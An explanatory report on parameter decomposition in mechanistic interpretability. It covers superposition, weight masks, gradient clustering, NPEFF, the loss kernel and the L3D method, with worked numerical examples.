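# Splitting a trained neural network into subnetworks and finding the tokens and logits each one affects

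## What it means to split a network by function

A neural network is a program made of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit its data. Nobody writes the resulting algorithm, and nothing in the weights marks where one operation stops and another starts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm from the weights. Parameter decomposition, one of the field's younger branches, divides a trained network's weights into parts that should each matter for only some inputs, then looks for the words or images on which each part matters most. If such parts exist, a researcher could study one without having to understand the whole network, or edit one without changing what the rest do. This report focuses mainly on Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), which breaks gradients into a few weight directions, and adversarial Parameter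 Decomposition (VPD), which looks for parts that can be removed without changing the output.

### Weights, outputs and gradients

A network's weights are stored in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Joined end to end, the entries of all the matrices form a single long vector, so the network is one point in a space with one dimension per weight. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model that is small by current standards, but whose vector still has about 67 million entries.

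A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (50,277 of them in that model). At each position it computes one raw score, a logit, for every token that could come next. An image classifier does the same with one logit per class. The softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

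If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a rise in one logit matters only relative to the others.

The KL divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, is the usual measure of how much two such outputs differ. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. If the first logit above drops from 2 to 1, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and the divergence from the old output to the new one is about 0.12.

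The gradient of a number like this is a vector with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the number changes when only that weight moves a little. A small step of size $\delta$ in some direction $v$ changes the number by roughly $\delta$ times the dot product of the gradient with $v$ (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). If the dot product is zero, the two vectors are orthogonal and the step has no effect to first order. This approximation holds only for small changes, so the gradient can't reliably predict what happens when a weight goes all the way to zero.

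A rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ takes the dot product of its input with a fixed vector $v$ and outputs that multiple of another fixed vector $u$. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes this as reading one direction and writing another. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed.

### Why neurons, heads and layers make poor parts

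A network's architecture already divides it into layers, which are whole stages of processing, attention heads, which move information between text positions, and neurons, which are individual numbers computed inside a layer. As Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate. But it is longer than it needs to be, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Heads and layers can also mix unrelated functions, and one computation may run across several of them. Some work disputes the case against neurons, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), but all the methods described here start from the view that neurons are poor units for splitting a network.

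The leading explanation for the untidiness is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all five features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

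Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of about 0.31, so when one feature is active, its neighbours also appear faintly active. This is called interference. The network can filter out much of it with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the filtering also shrinks values that should survive. Superposition is more worthwhile when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time, and when the space has many dimensions, because the number of almost-orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues also got simple computations, not just feature storage, to work in superposition, but warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

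If computations overlap in the same neurons and weights, sorting neurons or weights into groups cannot separate them. A direction in weight space can separate them better, because it may involve every weight a little. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) therefore defines a subnetwork as a direction in that space. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that uses one mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism may run through many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector in weight space implements it. On inputs that call for the fact, changing the weights along that vector changes the output. On all other inputs, setting the weights along it to zero makes no difference. The claim that such a vector exists in a real network is a conjecture, and most experiments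 in this area are attempts to test it.

### A worked example

A single 2-by-2 matrix is enough to show the idea. Let the network be one matrix, and let it receive two kinds of input, $A=(1,1)$ and $B=(1,-1)$. The matrix is a sum of two rank-one pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece reads along $(1,1)$ and writes along $(2,1)$. The second reads along $(1,-1)$ and writes along $(0,1)$. On input $A$, the first piece outputs $(4,2)$ and the second outputs zero, because the dot product of $(1,1)$ with $(1,-1)$ is zero. Deleting the second piece therefore doesn't change the output for $A$. On input $B$, the second piece produces the whole output, $(0,2)$, so deleting the first piece doesn't change it.

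Assigning each entry of the matrix to one piece or the other could not have produced this split, because some entries are sums of contributions from both pieces. Each piece contributes 1 to the 2 at the bottom left, and the 0 at the bottom right is the sum of a 1 from one piece and a −1 from the other.

Now let the second kind of input be $B=(1,0)$, which is not orthogonal to $A$, and let each piece again read along its own input:

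$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The full matrix sends $A$ to $(4,3)$. Removing the second piece, which was meant for $B$, changes the result to $(4,2)$, so that piece also contributed to the output for $A$. Removing the first piece, which was meant for $A$, has a larger effect on $B$, changing its output from $(2,2)$ to $(0,1)$.

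There is a way out in this case, because the same matrix has another split:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Here the first piece gives zero on $B$ and the second gives zero on $A$, so removing either piece again leaves the output on the other input unchanged. The matrix alone therefore does not determine its parts. Which split is useful depends on the inputs the network receives, and Cao and colleagues build their method on this point. With three kinds of input in two dimensions, a clean split is no longer possible. A reading direction can be orthogonal to one of the other inputs but not to two that point different ways, so each piece also responds to inputs other than its own. Chrisman and colleagues use the term circuit superposition for subnetworks that share weights and whose vectors are not orthogonal.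 They expect it in real networks because few computations would fit into a given set of weights if subnetworks had to be strictly orthogonal.

### Two assumptions

Every method of this kind assumes that each input uses only a few of the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this, since a network that used all its machinery on every input would have no separable parts to find. Weights can go unused on an input in at least two ways. They may read a direction orthogonal to the input, as in the example, or they may feed a ReLU neuron whose value stays at zero. In the finished VPD decomposition, an average text position uses 205 of 9,972 live parts, about 2.1%. This is consistent with the assumption but is only weak evidence for it, because training penalises every part it counts as needed.

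The other assumption is degeneracy, which means that many different weight settings produce the same outputs. In the first split above, input $A$ is indifferent to any change of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&-a\\b&-b\end{pmatrix}$$

and such changes fill two of the four dimensions of the weight space. Input $B$ is indifferent to a different two-dimensional set, in which both columns are equal. The only change that leaves both inputs alone is no change at all. A direction that matters for $A$ and not for $B$ therefore exists only because $B$, taken alone, has room to spare.

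Degeneracy over a network's whole training data is well supported. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attention head in which only the product of two matrices, $W_O W_V$, affects the output, so infinitely many pairs of matrices are equivalent. It also describes three less obvious sources: linearly dependent activations in a layer, linearly dependent gradients passed back to a layer, and ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs. Parameter decomposition depends on the stronger claim that a subset of the data leaves further directions free. Chrisman and colleagues present this as a likely extension, not an established result.

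To check for "the same outputs", the 2024 work compares the altered network's outputs with the original network's rather than with the correct answers, because two weight settings can reach the same average error while making different mistakes. L3D and VPD also work from the network's own outputs.

### Splitting weights or splitting activations

Most interpretability research splits activations, the numbers a network computes on a particular input, rather than weights, which stay fixed from one input to the next. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. A transcoder also uses only a few entries at a time, but it takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. These tools let a researcher ask of a given input, in the words of *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), "what fired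 and what did it do?" Researchers split activations mainly to learn what a network represents, whereas they split weights to learn which parts of it do the computing. Transcoders fall between the two because they imitate a layer's computation without using the weights that perform it.

Those who prefer to split weights argue, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) does, that a dictionary of activations describes the inputs and outputs of mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, adds that such a dictionary may pick up statistical patterns in the activations that the network never uses. Dictionaries are also prone to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary yields ever finer entries with no natural place to stop. Braun and colleagues give the example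 of a layer that only applies one linear map. A transcoder could keep splitting it indefinitely, but weight parts have to add up to the original weights, which they think removes the incentive. That requirement is not enough by itself, because Bushnaq and colleagues later described a worthless split that meets it, with one invented part for each training example and a leftover part that makes the sum correct. VPD tries to exclude such splits by requiring that the unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Its parts also stay within the original architecture, so editing a part edits the real network.

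One argument for working with activations is that features often behave like directions. In word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a model, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues argue that this happens because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a later neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction. The other argument is that activation methods have been applied to larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses ready-made transcoders with 163,840 dictionary entries each on the Qwen-3 family of language models, while VPD's largest published target has four layers. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* is pessimistic about this approach, but only tentatively, as the "may" indicates, and a commenter defending the post concedes that its argument is not conclusive.

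The two approaches have recently moved closer together. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is mathematically a special case of weight decomposition. Their own method jointly learns a dictionary of activations and a set of rank-one weight pieces, so that each piece is active when its dictionary entry is. They compared it with VPD on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. A language model saw four texts on which a piece was active and one text from a different piece, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for their pieces and 20% of the time for VPD's, which is the chance rate. This is a bad result for VPD at this scale, although the developers of a rival method ran the test. Automated scores also need some care, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that measures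 of this general kind can fail to tell a trained network from a random one.

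## Earlier methods: weight masks and grouping samples by gradient

Before L3D and VPD, researchers looked for subnetworks in a trained network in two main ways. Some picked a task and learned which weights the network needs for it. Others started by grouping inputs that depend on the same weights, reasoning that these inputs probably use the same mechanism.

### Learning which weights a task needs

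A weight mask assigns a one or a zero to each weight in a network. Multiplying the weights by the mask keeps those assigned a one and sets the rest to zero. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) used masks to adapt one fixed network to several tasks, learning a separate mask for every new task. Each mask adds one bit per weight. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) used masks to inspect what a network had already learned.

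Their procedure starts from a network that has finished training. The researcher freezes its weights and chooses a target task, usually a subset of the original training data. Each weight $w_i$ then gets a learned score $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping it:

$$P(\text{keep } w_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

The scores start at a value that makes this probability 0.9. At each step the program draws random masks, runs the masked network on the target task and adjusts the scores to reduce the errors. A yes-or-no draw has no useful gradient, so the program uses the gradient of a smooth version of the draw. A penalty proportional to the sum of the scores pushes them all down, so only weights the task needs keep a high score. At the end, the program keeps weights with a probability above 0.5 and removes the others. Each mask value must be 0 or 1 because values in between could rescale the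 weights and build a new function instead of revealing one the network already had.

A penalty that is too weak leaves weights in the mask that the task doesn't need, so different tasks seem to share more weights than they do, while one that is too strong removes essential weights. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty by training a mask on the full task. They raised the penalty until performance began to drop, then lowered it until the masked network kept, for example, more than 95% of its original performance.

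In one experiment, networks learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, $a+b$ and $c+d$, modulo 100. In an ordinary feedforward network, keeping only the weights in the first pair's mask gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1%, the chance rate, on the other. Deleting those weights instead left 94% accuracy on the second pair and 20% on the first. The network had largely learned addition twice, although a single adder could have served both pairs. To check that the method could detect sharing, the experiment also included a hand-edited network in which both pairs reached the hidden layers in the same form. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

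In a follow-up experiment, Csordás and colleagues left the input and output layers whole and deleted the first pair's weights only from the hidden layers. The network still scored around 90% on both pairs. They suspect that it contained several sets of weights that could each perform the task, but they could not explain the result. So even when a mask shows that a set of weights is enough for a task, the intact network may also rely on other weights.

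### Removing one image class

Their best-known experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested a simple convolutional network (a common design for images) and ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% accuracy. They trained eleven masks for each network. They trained the control mask on images from all ten classes and each of the others on images from only nine, so that the penalty could remove any weights needed only for the missing class.

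Such a mask could have simply cut the missing class's connections in the output layer, which would not have shown how the network recognises the class. To prevent this, Csordás and colleagues fixed the output layer's mask to one trained on all ten classes. They then ran every masked network on validation images from all ten.

In the simple network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, depending on the class. In ResNet-110, it fell by almost 100%. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell little in either network. The simple network used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In a version without dropout, the falls in accuracy were roughly 30 to 40% smaller.

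Removing the weights for "airplane" made the network misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, probably because images of all three tend to have blue backgrounds. Cats and dogs were even more closely linked, since removing the weights for one improved accuracy on the other. The masks were also repeatable. Two masks trained independently on the same network for the same pair of classes shared 93% of their weights, on average over 100 comparisons.

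These large effects support the assumption that each input needs only some of the weights, but they may exaggerate how exclusive those weights are. When a mask is trained without airplanes, recognising them doesn't improve its accuracy, and a weight that pushes a bird towards "airplane" reduces it. Training can therefore remove a weight because it pushes inputs towards the missing class, even if other classes use it somewhat. The result for cats and dogs fits this explanation.

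The method's main limit is that a person must name the task first. A researcher who suspects a network has weights for airplanes can look for them, but the method will not find a function nobody thought of. A mask also keeps or drops each weight whole, so it cannot separate pieces that share a weight, like those in the earlier worked example. A mask that performs well on its task can still be unreliable unless it also performs well under adversarial ablation.

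### Grouping tokens by gradient

Researchers can look for functions without naming them first by starting from the inputs. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn discrete skills, which they call quanta, and that larger models perform better because they learn more of them. To look for these skills in a real model, they grouped tokens by how each prediction depends on the weights.

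They used the smallest model in Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. It has 19 million weights, not counting the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. Their samples were 10,000 tokens, each with the text before it, that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1, or a probability above about 90%. For each token they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, scaled it to length 1 and measured its angle to every other gradient. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups with similar gradients. They reasoned that predictions that use the same weights should have large gradient entries in the same places, while the gradients of predictions that use different weights should barely overlap.

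Many of the groups made sense, though not all. In most of them the model was predicting one particular token, but Michaud and colleagues read the examples and usually found a common reason for the prediction too. One group, continuations of numerical sequences, is more interesting because the model had to produce a different number each time, so a shared output can't explain the grouping.

The theory also predicts that group sizes will fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, if some skills are much more common than others in the way it requires. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

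The method's main weakness is that it puts each token in only one group, as if each prediction used only one skill. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic", and their data are evidence against it. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved over several increases in size rather than in one jump. Under their theory, this means that several skills contribute to predicting those tokens. The method also takes a lot of compute, so they ran it only on the smallest model. It lists examples that seem to belong together but doesn't explain how the model handles them.

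### Factoring the per-example Fisher matrix

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, allowed several factors to contribute to each prediction. They argue that clustering works only on confident predictions, which biases it towards simple linguistic behaviour, and that the gradient for one output captures only a slice of what the model is doing. Their method, NPEFF, describes each sample $x$ by a matrix that covers every possible output $y$:

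$$F(x)=\sum_y p(y|x)\,\nabla\log p(y|x)\,\nabla\log p(y|x)^\top$$

This is the per-example Fisher matrix. To build it, take the gradient of each output's log-probability with respect to the weights, multiply that gradient by itself to form a rank-one matrix, and average these matrices in proportion to the outputs' probabilities. The matrix is useful because it predicts how far a small change $\delta$ in the weights will move the whole output distribution:

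$$D(p_{\text{before}}\,\|\,p_{\text{after}})\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$$

Suppose a model has two weights and two possible outputs, and its logits differ by $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. If both outputs have a probability of 0.5, the input $(2,0)$ has the Fisher matrix

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first weight by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.005, and changing the second weight has no effect. With two outputs, raising one probability always lowers the other, so both gradients lie on the same line and the matrix contains a single direction. With more outputs, the matrix can contain several directions, so it can record several factors at once.

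A full matrix for a model with billions of weights would have quintillions of entries. Matena and Raffel never build one. They store a few probability-weighted gradients per sample and compress each to between 8,192 and 16,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. Then they look for components that many samples share, by minimising

$$\sum_i\Big\|F_i-\sum_j W_{ij}\,h_jh_j^\top\Big\|^2\qquad\text{with } W_{ij}\ge 0$$

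$F_i$ is the matrix for sample $i$, scaled to a standard size. Each $h_j$ is a direction in the compressed weight space, and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of component $j$ in sample $i$. The strengths can't be negative, so components add up without canceling. A sample can have several strong components, whereas a clustering algorithm would assign it to just one group.

In the revised version of the paper, Matena and Raffel applied this to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, on four tasks: classifying the sentiment of short texts (SST2), the topics of questions on Yahoo Answers and the intent behind users' requests (CLINC150, with 151 classes), and answering trivia questions (TriviaQA). They interpreted each component by listing the samples where it was strongest. For one component, these were all questions about losing weight quickly, and for another, they were all questions about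 the year a famous person died.

To check that they weren't imagining these themes, they mixed the lists with groups of random examples and asked two people per group whether the examples had anything in common. The raters saw a definite or possible theme in 78% of the components for Yahoo Answers and 90% of those for TriviaQA, compared with 3% and 1% of the random groups. This is good evidence that the lists are coherent, but it covers only the strongest examples, and a shared theme in the text doesn't show what the model computes from it.

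Matena and Raffel also looked for factors that the model's final answer hides. They counted the components whose 16 strongest samples all had the same correct label but not the same predicted label. Such a component picks out a real category even where something else in the model outweighs it. These components made up 15% of the total on SST2, 20.5% on CLINC150 and only 1.9% on Yahoo Answers. Gradient clustering produced none on these tasks, and nearly all its clusters followed the model's prediction.

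On SST2, SmolLM2 classified 63.8% of the texts correctly with no worked examples in its prompt and 91.6% with six. Matena and Raffel took NPEFF components from the model without examples, labelled each one positive or negative according to the correct labels of its strongest samples, and classified the texts by a vote among the components. The vote was right 88.7% of the time and agreed with the six-example model on 89% of the texts. The model apparently already distinguished the classes without examples, and the examples mostly helped it output the answer. Gradient clusters did nearly as well, with 84.8%, so this result is only weak support for NPEFF in particular.

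### Disturbing the weights along a component

A component matters for parameter decomposition only if moving the real network's weights along its direction affects the output. The directions $h_j$ are in the compressed space, so Matena and Raffel first had to reconstruct them in the full weight space. Many full-space directions compress to the same list of numbers, so their algorithm favoured those with few large entries. They also subtracted most of the overlap with other components. They then moved the weights a fixed distance along the resulting direction and compared the KL divergence on the component's 16 strongest samples with the divergence on random samples. The table gives the average ratio of these two divergences over many components. The variant in the second row uses only the gradient for the most likely output, and gradient clustering uses the average gradient of each cluster.

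| Method | SST2 | Yahoo Answers | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| NPEFF with one gradient per sample | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |

On TriviaQA, changing the weights along an NPEFF component disturbed predictions on the component's strongest samples about 45 times as much as predictions on random samples. The strongest samples had slightly smaller Fisher matrices than average, so they were not unusually sensitive to weight changes in general, and the directions clearly have selective effects. The ratios somewhat overstate this selectivity, though, because Matena and Raffel tried both signs of each direction and reported the better one, and tested each direction on samples that had helped to determine it.

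The variant that takes less compute does slightly better here but is worse at finding hidden factors. On Yahoo Answers, 95% of its components followed a single prediction, compared with 36% for full NPEFF. Matena and Raffel think this explains its advantage in the table, since disturbing the dominant factor behind a prediction changes the prediction more.

With 512 components, NPEFF's reconstruction loss on new SST2 samples was still 0.40, where 1 means that nothing was reconstructed. Adding components lowers the loss but also causes the feature splitting seen in activation dictionaries. NPEFF also doesn't require the components to add up to the network's weights. Its reconstruction step assumes that a component involves few weights, but superposition suggests that one computation may be spread thinly over many. Matena and Raffel warn against inferring from a component's top examples that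 it implements a specific algorithm.

### Comparing losses under random weight changes

A gradient describes the network at one exact setting of its weights, and degeneracy makes some features of that setting arbitrary. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compare inputs over a whole neighbourhood of settings instead. They draw random weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$ from the distribution

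$$p(w)\propto e^{-\beta L(w)}\,e^{-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2}$$

where $L$ is the loss on the training data. The first factor favours weights that still perform well, and the second keeps them close to the original. In practice a program starts at $w^*$ and takes many small noisy steps, recording the loss $\ell$ on every input of interest as it goes. The loss kernel of two inputs $z$ and $z'$ is the covariance of their losses over these random weights:

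$$K(z,z')=\mathrm{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\big]$$

If the same weight changes raise the loss on both inputs, the covariance is high, which suggests that the network processes them similarly. Dividing by the two standard deviations turns the covariance into a correlation. For small changes that are equally likely in all directions, this correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients, which closely links the method to gradient clustering. Unlike gradient clustering, the loss kernel allows larger weight changes when they leave overall performance intact, and it can detect effects that a gradient misses.

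Adam and colleagues first tried it on a small transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. Each operation had its own input tokens, to encourage separate mechanisms. If the two operations used entirely separate weights, the covariance between an addition and a division should be zero. For 10,000 inputs, these covariances clustered tightly around zero, while pairs from the same operation had much larger covariances. Both results fit the theory, but Adam and colleagues could not confirm that the mechanisms were separate because they had not worked out how the model performs either operation.

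The main experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A map based on the correlations between all pairs of 10,000 validation images placed strongly correlated images close together. Animals were separate from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs formed a large region that merged into other mammals and then birds, while insects and crustaceans had regions of their own. This arrangement broadly matched WordNet, the hierarchy of English word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. Neighbouring images often shared a colour, texture or layout as well as a subject.

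An untrained copy of the network gave no coherent map. During training, the broad division between animals and things appeared first and the finer groups later, so the structure came from learning and not just from the images. But agreement with WordNet is only an indirect test, because dogs look alike and almost any reasonable measure of similarity would group them together. The map also doesn't show which weights mattered, since each correlation averages over thousands or millions of simultaneous weight changes.

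Weight masks identify weights for a task, but a researcher has to specify the task first. Gradient clusters and the loss kernel don't require a named task, but they produce groups of samples, so a researcher who wants to test the mechanism behind a group still has to find a weight direction to change. NPEFF comes closest to providing one, though only after compression and an uncertain reconstruction. L3D, by Chrisman and colleagues, is more direct because it decomposes the gradients themselves into directions in weight space.

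## Decomposing gradients into a few weight directions

Chrisman and colleagues introduced L3D in April 2025 to analyze a trained network without changing its weights. For each sample, L3D measures the distance between the network's output on that sample and its output on another. It then computes a gradient, which describes how small changes in the weights would affect that distance. L3D looks for a set of weight directions, the subnetworks, that can rebuild each gradient from only a few directions.

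### The divergence gradient

For a sample $x_i$ and a randomly drawn reference sample $x_r$, the divergence gradient is

$$g_i=\nabla_W D\big(f(x_i,W),\,y_r\big)\Big|_{W=W_0},\qquad y_r=f(x_r,W_0)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $W_0$ are its trained weights, and $D$ measures the distance between two outputs. Chrisman and colleagues use KL divergence for networks that output probabilities and a normalized squared error for toy networks that output plain numbers. The reference output $y_r$ stays constant, so the gradient reflects only changes in the output on $x_i$.

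L3D needs a reference because an output's distance from itself is zero. This is the minimum, so the gradient at $W_0$ is also zero and contains no information. NPEFF avoids this problem by using a second-order quantity, the Fisher matrix, while L3D can use ordinary gradients because it compares two different outputs. The correct answer could also be the reference, but a well-trained network is often nearly right, which makes the gradient tiny.

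If $D$ is half the squared distance between the outputs, the gradient has a simple form:

$$g_i=J_i^\top\big(f(x_i,W_0)-y_r\big)$$

$J_i$ is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. If the loss is KL divergence with the reference as its first argument, the formula is the same, except that $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the logits and the bracket contains the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

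Suppose a network multiplies its first input by one weight and its second input by another, and both weights equal 1. On the input $(2,1)$ it outputs $(2,1)$. A reference output of $(0,1)$ differs only in the first number and gives the gradient $(4,0)$, while a reference of $(2,3)$ differs only in the second and gives $(0,-2)$. Both weights affect the output on this sample, but each reference gives a nonzero gradient for only one of them. L3D draws new references throughout training, and its impact score averages over several of them.

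### Choosing the reference

Chrisman and colleagues considered using a uniform output, an average output or the output on another sample as the reference. A uniform output has the same value everywhere, regardless of what the network normally produces. A language model, for example, gives most tokens a very low probability and a few common ones a much higher probability, so many of its outputs differ from a uniform one in similar ways. Chrisman and colleagues expected a uniform reference to favour subnetworks that act on outputs with particularly high or low values.

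The average output over a batch or the whole training set takes the data into account, but it may not resemble any output the network produces. If an image classifier is nearly certain about every image, its average output is a mixture of classes that it never gives for any single image. Averaging can also hide that certain outputs rise and fall together.

Chrisman and colleagues chose the output on another random sample as the reference because it is always realistic. But this reference keeps changing, and the extra noise could slow training. They considered it the most principled and least biased of the three options but didn't compare them rigorously. In early prototypes on toy models, all three seemed to give reasonable results, and random references caused no visible convergence problems.

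The two-weight network shows another reason to use random references instead of an average one. The average of $(0,1)$ and $(2,3)$ is $(1,2)$, which gives the gradient $(2,-1)$, the average of the two earlier gradients. This always happens with squared error because the gradient is linear in $y_r$. Averaging the references therefore combines two gradients that each involve one weight into a gradient that involves both, which makes the separate parts harder to find. It is unclear how much this matters in a real network, since averaging also removes noise.

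### Mapping gradients to subnetworks and back

L3D learns two matrices. For a network with $n_w$ weights and a decomposition into $n_v$ subnetworks, $V_{in}$ has $n_v$ rows and $n_w$ columns, and $V_{out}$ has $n_w$ rows and $n_v$ columns. Each row of $V_{in}$ turns a gradient into one number, the coefficient of one subnetwork. Each column of $V_{out}$ is the subnetwork itself, a direction with one entry per weight. The arrangement resembles a sparse autoencoder with gradients in place of activations. One training step works as follows:

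1. Draw a reference for each sample in a batch and compute the divergence gradients $g_i$.
2. Compute the coefficients $c_i=V_{in}\,g_i$.
3. Keep the coefficients with the largest absolute values across the batch and set the others to zero.
4. Use the surviving coefficients to rebuild each gradient as a sum of subnetworks.
5. Measure the reconstruction error and adjust $V_{in}$ and $V_{out}$ to reduce it.
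6. Rescale each column of $V_{out}$ to length 1.

The rebuilt gradient and the reconstruction error are

$$\hat g_i=V_{out}\,\Lambda_i V_{in}\,g_i,\qquad L=\frac{\|g-\hat g\|_2}{\|g\|_2}$$

where $\Lambda_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coefficient that survives and a 0 for each that doesn't, and $g$ and $\hat g$ contain the gradients of the whole batch. Chrisman and colleagues rescale the columns to keep the two matrices similar in magnitude. This also makes the selection fairer. Without it, training could double a column of $V_{out}$ and halve the matching row of $V_{in}$, which would leave the rebuilt gradient unchanged but make the halved coefficient less likely to survive.

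As an example, take the gradient $(3,4,0.5,0)$ and the subnetworks $(0.6,0.8,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,0)$, and let $V_{in}$ be the transpose of $V_{out}$, so that each coefficient is the dot product of the gradient with a subnetwork. The coefficients are

$$0.6\times3+0.8\times4=5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\times0.5=0.5$$

If L3D keeps only the 5, the rebuilt gradient is $(3,4,0,0)$. The missing part has length 0.5 and the original gradient has length 5.02, so the error is about 0.10. Keeping only the 0.5 would give an error of about 0.995, and keeping both would give zero. The error is a share of the gradient's length, while shares of variance, which are more familiar in statistics, use squared lengths. An L3D error of 0.4 therefore corresponds to 16% of the squared length.

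### When subnetworks overlap

The subnetworks in that example are orthogonal, which makes the transpose a good choice for $V_{in}$. L3D learns the two matrices separately, and this helps when subnetworks overlap. Let the subnetworks be $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,0.8)$, and let the gradient be $2v_1+5v_2=(5,4)$. Dot products with the subnetworks give coefficients of 5 and 6.2. Both are too high because each also picks up some of the other subnetwork's contribution, and rebuilding the gradient from them gives $(8.72,4.96)$, an error of 0.60. A better choice is

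$$V_{in}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

which gives coefficients of 2 and 5 and rebuilds the gradient exactly. Each row has a dot product of 1 with its own subnetwork and 0 with the other.

But this also makes the coefficients harder to interpret. For the gradient $5v_2=(3,4)$, the coefficient of $v_1$ is zero, so L3D treats the sample as one that doesn't use $v_1$. Moving the weights along $v_1$ still changes the divergence, at a rate of 3, because the first-order effect of the move depends on the gradient's dot product with $v_1$. A low coefficient therefore means that L3D can rebuild the gradient without that subnetwork, but moving the weights along it may still change the divergence. A low coefficient reliably indicates a small effect only when the rows of $V_{in}$ point the same way as the columns of $V_{out}$. Chrisman and colleagues expect real subnetworks to overlap,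 so they need separate tests that move the weights and measure the effect.

### Keeping the largest coefficients in a batch

L3D selects subnetworks with batchTopK, a rule from research on sparse autoencoders. The rule pools the coefficients of all samples in a batch and keeps the largest fraction $k$ of them, so the number of subnetworks can vary between samples. Chrisman and colleagues set $k=0.1$ in all their experiments. With 100 subnetworks and a batch of 32 samples, L3D then keeps 320 of the 3,200 coefficients. That is 10 per sample on average, but one sample may get 30 and another none.

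This flexibility makes sense if some samples need more computations than others. But the rule compares absolute sizes, so samples with long gradients tend to keep more coefficients, and a gradient may be long only because the random reference was very different. The selection also depends on the other samples in the batch, so the same coefficient can be kept in one batch and dropped in another.

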